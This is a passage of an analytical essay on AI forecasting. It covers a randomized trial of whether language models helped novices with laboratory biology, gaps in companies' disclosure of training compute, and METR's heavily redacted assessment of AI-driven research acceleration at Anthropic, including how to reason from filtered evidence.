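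Most forecasters barely changed their estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered both before and after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

People who were not reassured can reply that the number of people who can do this work matters more than how the average novice performs. The trial can't exclude a doubling of a small success rate, which would double that number. The participants also worked only four hours a day for eight weeks, whereas a determined person could continue for a year. Many participants ran out of time, and the language-model group tended to be further along when the trial ended. With more time, that lead might have become a difference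 in completions, or the internet group might have caught up.

Both sides can accept the trial's figures. They show that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but they leave open whether the models modestly increased the small number who succeed.

### Other tasks, skilled users and later models

The result does not cover work, people or models that the trial did not include, though many readers extend it to them. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some tasks and presented them separately, so the result does not show how far AI helps with obtaining supplies, planning a project or joining its stages. AI seems to help more with written problems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with language models scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test on which leading experts averaged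 22%. The most recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

A trained biologist might gain more from AI than a novice does, because a biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, though a biologist also needs less help. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Novices might also gain more if they became better at using AI. Participants had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image to the models. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

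Extending the result to later models is the least justified inference. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. How much we can infer about newer models from the participants' failures depends on whether they were held back by their own manual skill or by the models' advice.

In the cloning task, 56 people in the language-model group requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show that practical skill was the main obstacle. Researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The success rate was therefore 41% among people with a workable plan, compared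 with 21% among those who had requested the correct materials. Transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, correcting one kind of mistake could change the result for a whole task.

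No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year. The internet group's results will remain a useful baseline for those trials, because newer models don't change what people can do without AI.

After the forecasters saw the results, their median prediction for the language-model group's success rate in a repeat was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the true rate reached 11% and the internet group's stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have about a one-in-six chance of a significant result. A repeat would be more informative if its main outcome were one that about half the internet group could reach. Doubling the odds of success would then raise the rate from 50% to 67%, and a trial with 153 participants would detect that increase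 roughly two times in three.

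## What laboratories keep private: missing compute figures and a redacted assessment

AI companies hold many of the figures that forecasters most want, and they decide which to publish. A company may withhold a figure because rivals could use it, because it is embarrassing, or because nobody has pressed for it. The reason affects what a forecaster can infer from the missing figure.

One such figure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many forecasts start from compute because its growth is easier to predict than the growth of ability. The forecaster estimates how ability has risen with compute so far, projects how much compute companies will be able to afford, and works out when models should reach a given level of ability. This method requires models whose compute and ability are both known.

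### Seven models with both figures

Costa's preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) counts such models in a sample of 62 that he selected, with a cut-off of 12 August 2026. The sample is incomplete, and he notes four known models that it leaves out. The compute figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, the website Our World in Data and developers' own reports. He measures ability by METR's 50% time horizon. Costa lists affiliations with the companies AIx4All and HCLTech, a genomics programme in Brasília and a cancer biology programme in Chicago, and describes the work as independent.

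| Public figures | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

A closed model is one whose developer keeps its parameters private, unlike an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The sample lacks a compute figure for 19 closed models, including every one from 2026, so the seven closed models with both figures provide no direct evidence about the current frontier.

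An analyst can still draw a line through seven points, but applying it to the other 19 models assumes that, among models trained with similar compute, companies were as likely to disclose the figure for strong models as for weak ones. Suppose ten models used the same compute. Five have a one-hour horizon, and the other five, trained with better methods, have a four-hour horizon, so the geometric mean is two hours. If companies disclose the compute of all five weak models but only one of the strong ones, the geometric mean of the six public models is 76 minutes, and the forecaster will underestimate what models trained with that much compute can do.

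Withholding figures based only on compute would do less harm. If companies hid every training run above a certain size, the relation among smaller runs would remain correct, and the forecaster would only have to consider whether it held for larger ones. Costa thinks the gaps can't be treated as random, because disclosure varies with the developer, the date, and whether the model is open. The compute figures may well be missing not at random.

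Even with full disclosure, forecasters would struggle to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, because companies improved their methods while adding compute. Suppose that every two years compute grows tenfold, which by itself multiplies horizons by four, and better methods multiply them by another four. Someone who fits a line to horizons against compute will attribute the whole 16-fold gain to compute. If compute then grows only tenfold in four years while methods improve at the same rate as before, extending the line gives a 16-fold gain, but horizons will rise 64-fold. Researchers can study such questions with families of small models trained under controlled conditions, such as Pythia, but companies don't publish comparable records for their best models.

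METR works around the missing compute figures by plotting horizons against release dates. A forecast from that chart assumes that compute and methods will keep improving roughly as they have, so it can't show what would happen if chips became scarce. The forecast also relies on one organisation. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, and he points out that nobody can estimate METR's bias without other long-running test programmes. For the seven models METR measured with both its older and newer task suites, a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6).

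### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside reviewer who sees a company's private data can fill some of these gaps. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to the long extracts in Mowshowitz's commentary, METR interviewed about 15 people and saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and internal surveys. It did not test the unreleased models itself, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share data it considered too sensitive.

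The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam also used. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, which, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about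 equally well.

Those assumptions matter because they determine how much each correct answer counts in an index. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test may be a small or large improvement, depending on how much harder the last questions are than the rest. Recent models score near the top of many tests, so a small change in the assumed difficulty of those questions can raise or lower their measured gains while hardly affecting older models.

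*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for those years would have been 20% faster, the 1.9 would shrink to 1.6. Forecasters should therefore be careful about applying Anthropic's ratio to the whole industry, because a company that is catching up can double its pace while the frontier moves no faster.

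METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its subjective estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. Readers can't check the claim about compute because Anthropic's compute figures are among those missing from the public record. They can't check the 80% estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

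### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that three of these, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

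The change from 1.7 to 1.9 understates how useful these models were. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos had brought a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The table compares a single jump of seven points, six months after October 2025, with a lasting doubling of the pace, assuming that Anthropic's models used to gain 14 points a year.

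| Months after October 2025 | Points gained with one jump | Points gained at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 17.5 | 21 |
| 12 | 21 | 28 |

At six months, the two explanations fit the data equally well. Only later models can distinguish between them, and in autumn 2026 the ones that would have settled the question were still private, so outsiders had only a truncated series of public releases.

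The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that both explanations are partly right. Luisa Rodriguez summarises his argument in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a jump in ability. Once the analyst allows for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example, an acceleration of 1.9 means a gain of about 27 points in a year. A jump of seven points plus a pace 1.4 times the old one gives the same total, and the two paths are never more than about three and a half points apart during the year.

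Ord's argument does not necessarily contradict METR's finding about compute, because a training run can be much larger than the one before it and still lie on a company's long-term trend if the previous runs had fallen below that trend. Compute figures for each model would show whether this happened.

Unreleased models can also make progress look faster than it is if an analyst dates them differently from released ones. If staff normally use a model for three months before its release, and a chart uses release dates for old models but dates of internal access for new ones, a year of progress will seem to take nine months, and the dating alone will make the pace look a third faster. According to Brinsa, METR used the day most Anthropic employees gained access, which allows it to put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

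### What Anthropic and its staff had said

Anthropic has set its threshold for taking stronger security measures at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

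Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public wording fit 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a reader who knew only that the figure was "significantly" above one and below two might have guessed 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

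METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic later changed its position. Luisa Rodriguez reports that the company says in a filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

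Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. METR's ratio compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas the August statement compared research with AI to research without it. If the pace has doubled, but would have risen to only 1.2 times its past level without the extra help from AI, that help makes research about 1.7 times as fast. AI's full effect would be somewhat larger, because it was already helping before October 2025, but the pace could still have doubled before AI alone was enough to double it.

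Staff estimates are much higher than any of these figures. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees using the best internal model reported in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

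A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be real. Suppose that 55% of the time needed to produce a better model is work that AI speeds up, and the other 45% is waiting for training runs and other things it doesn't affect. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / individual speed-up)

A sixfold individual speed-up gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and a twelvefold one gives 2.0. If AI made the work instantaneous, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2. Under these assumptions, the doubling of the staff's answers would mean about 9% faster progress.

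Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That assumption is doubtful, because people have less reason to keep code short when a program writes it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

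Even a clear productivity figure can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge productivity gains.

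### What Anthropic removed

Before METR began its assessment, it and Anthropic agreed on what METR could publish. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. The findings did depend significantly on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

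Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially valuable. He added that publishing them could give others a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

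Redaction removed most of the argument from the Anthropic assessment, but an earlier METR report, on GPT-5, lost only some detail. Sato listed on LessWrong what METR had left out of that report, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

In October 2026, Anthropic separately agreed to give six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that under this arrangement the company can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Readers could then learn when METR considers a redaction unjustified, though they still couldn't see the missing text.

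### Two redaction rules

A redacted report shows only what passed redaction, just as the ichthyologist's catch contains only the fish his net could hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* argues that the same facts can support different conclusions, depending on how the person presenting them chose what to include. A reader therefore has to consider how likely this combination of visible and missing evidence would be under each hypothesis.

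Suppose a reviewer collects ten findings about whether a company's progress has doubled. If it has, each finding has a 2/3 chance of pointing towards a doubling. If it hasn't, the chance is 1/3. The company removes six of the findings. Of the remaining four, two point towards a doubling and two point away from it.

If the company chose the six without regard to what they showed, the visible findings cancel out, and the reader should not change their mind. If the company instead first removed findings that point towards a doubling, and removed others only when those ran out, then all six missing findings pointed towards a doubling, because two such findings are still visible. The full file then contains eight findings for a doubling and two against. Each finding changes the odds by a factor of two, so the evidence favours a doubling by 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

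| Redaction rule | What the same report implies |
|---|---|
| Remove findings without regard to direction | Even odds |
| Remove evidence of a doubling first | 64 to 1 for a doubling |
| Either rule, each equally likely beforehand | About 1.6 to 1 for a doubling |

A reader who doesn't know the rule ends up with odds close to those they started with. The third row is nearer to the first than to the second because, if progress hasn't doubled, the file is very unlikely to contain eight findings for a doubling, and almost all the chance of seeing this report comes from the neutral rule. If the company had instead removed the evidence *against* a doubling first, the same four findings would favour no doubling by 64 to 1.

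Anthropic's stated rule for redaction concerns commercial value, not whether the evidence suggests faster or slower progress, but the two may be related. A description of a technique meant to speed up research is more useful to a rival if the technique works, so removing such descriptions would tend to remove evidence of acceleration. Descriptions of failures can be valuable too, since rivals can learn from them which ideas to avoid. The rule therefore gives only a slight reason to think that the missing evidence points towards faster progress.

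The August report offers a rare chance to compare what a company published with what it withheld. The private text included one statement that the figure might exceed two and another that the estimate was more likely too high. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. This is some evidence that Anthropic's public statements lean towards the lower figure, but a single report written for a different purpose can't establish how the company chose its redactions in November.

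### When silence is telling

A result in economics suggests treating any silence with suspicion. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that if sellers can disclose quality at no cost and buyers can verify what they say, only the worst sellers will stay silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If everyone stays silent, buyers assume 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The silent sellers now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and this continues until only sellers with quality near zero stay silent.

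The result weakens when disclosure has a cost. If disclosing costs a seller 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent. A seller at 20 is indifferent, because disclosing leaves 20 − 10 = 10, the average quality of the sellers below. If disclosing costs 40, everyone below 80 stays silent, and buyers can infer little from silence. At a cost above 50, nobody discloses.

Anthropic says that disclosing its research methods would do great harm, both to itself and to safety. That is believable for details a rival could copy, so withholding them is weak evidence that they are embarrassing. It is a less convincing reason for the wording of the August report, because telling readers that a ratio was close to two would hardly have helped a competitor. Total training compute is an intermediate case, since readers could learn something from it about a company's spending and strategy, but not how to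 reproduce its methods.

Readers also need to know when something is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called the August report a moderately positive surprise because it admitted to so many problems, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst ones without saying so. METR's right to announce redactions removes this doubt about its own report, but not about data that Anthropic never showed METR. An announced redaction resembles a censored value, because readers know that the case exists, while a silent omission resembles truncation.

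### What an outsider can conclude

Since METR could publish its main conclusion freely, readers can treat that conclusion as evidence even though they can't see most of what led to it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often METR would reach the conclusion if it were true and how often it would do so if it were false. Suppose a reader initially gives a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't, the reader should raise that estimate to 63%. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the reader should raise it only to 39%. Readers can't get these rates from the published report, so they have to estimate them by judging how reliable METR is.

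There are several reasons to trust the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and reviewers are less likely to mistakenly find something they doubted. METR also published its internal disagreements and the analyses that gave lower figures. It accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, and Anthropic chose to invite it. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's would be, because Anthropic is about to sell shares and rapid progress appeals to investors, but rapid progress also commits Anthropic to expensive precautions.

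Critics can test only the evidence that Anthropic did not redact. When Ord argued that the benchmark scores show an acceleration of 1.4, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Luisa Rodriguez reports that METR took the twofold figure more seriously because of the hidden evidence. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but it makes the conclusion very hard to challenge from outside, since a defender can always answer an objection to the visible evidence by saying that stronger evidence exists. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the acceleration with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced. His check supports the claim that progress has sped up, but public scores can't show how much of the speedup AI caused.

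METR's finding about the future deserves more caution. It saw no evidence of bottlenecks in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. How much that tells us depends on how likely METR was to notice a bottleneck if there was one. If the initial probability of a serious bottleneck was 50% and METR had a 60% chance of spotting it, finding none lowers the probability to 29%. With a 20% chance of spotting it, the probability falls only to 44%. METR says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail and that it isn't confident in its current view, which suggests that its chance of spotting one was well below 100%. Anthropic removed the analysis that might have helped readers estimate that chance.

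A second reviewer with the same access would help, especially if it reached its conclusion before hearing METR's. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic has promised its own account of how fast it is progressing, but Anthropic also chose the redactions.

### How forecasters responded

The report changed some forecasts considerably. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. He said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Mowshowitz changed his view only a little, because he had already expected something similar. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research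 its models lead, and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

Some people compared the report with the AI 2027 scenario, in which research doesn't reach a twofold speed-up until early 2027. By that measure, reality is a few months ahead. But the scenario describes how much AI multiplies the speed of research, while METR's measurement compares growth in benchmark scores with an earlier period. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, the multiplier from its extra help would be about 1.7. If the acceleration was 1.4-fold, as Ord estimates, the multiplier would be about 1.3.

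If the pace of progress has doubled and stays doubled, a milestone that a forecaster expected after another 20 years at the old pace would arrive in 10. METR's wider range, 1.3 to 3, would put it between 15 and just under seven years away, and Ord's 1.4 would put it about 14 years away. These figures assume that the acceleration applies to whatever abilities the milestone requires, but Anthropic's index mostly measures tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on open-ended work could have sped up less, or more, since METR found signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

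The shortest timelines assume that the pace will keep doubling as better AI builds still better AI. Luisa Rodriguez describes how two years of progress could then fit into six months, then three, then six weeks. METR considers further acceleration a significant risk and saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. But the published index shows only one change of pace, around October 2025, and calculating when the next doubling will come requires an interval between at least two. Anthropic removed most of METR's evidence on whether another change has begun.
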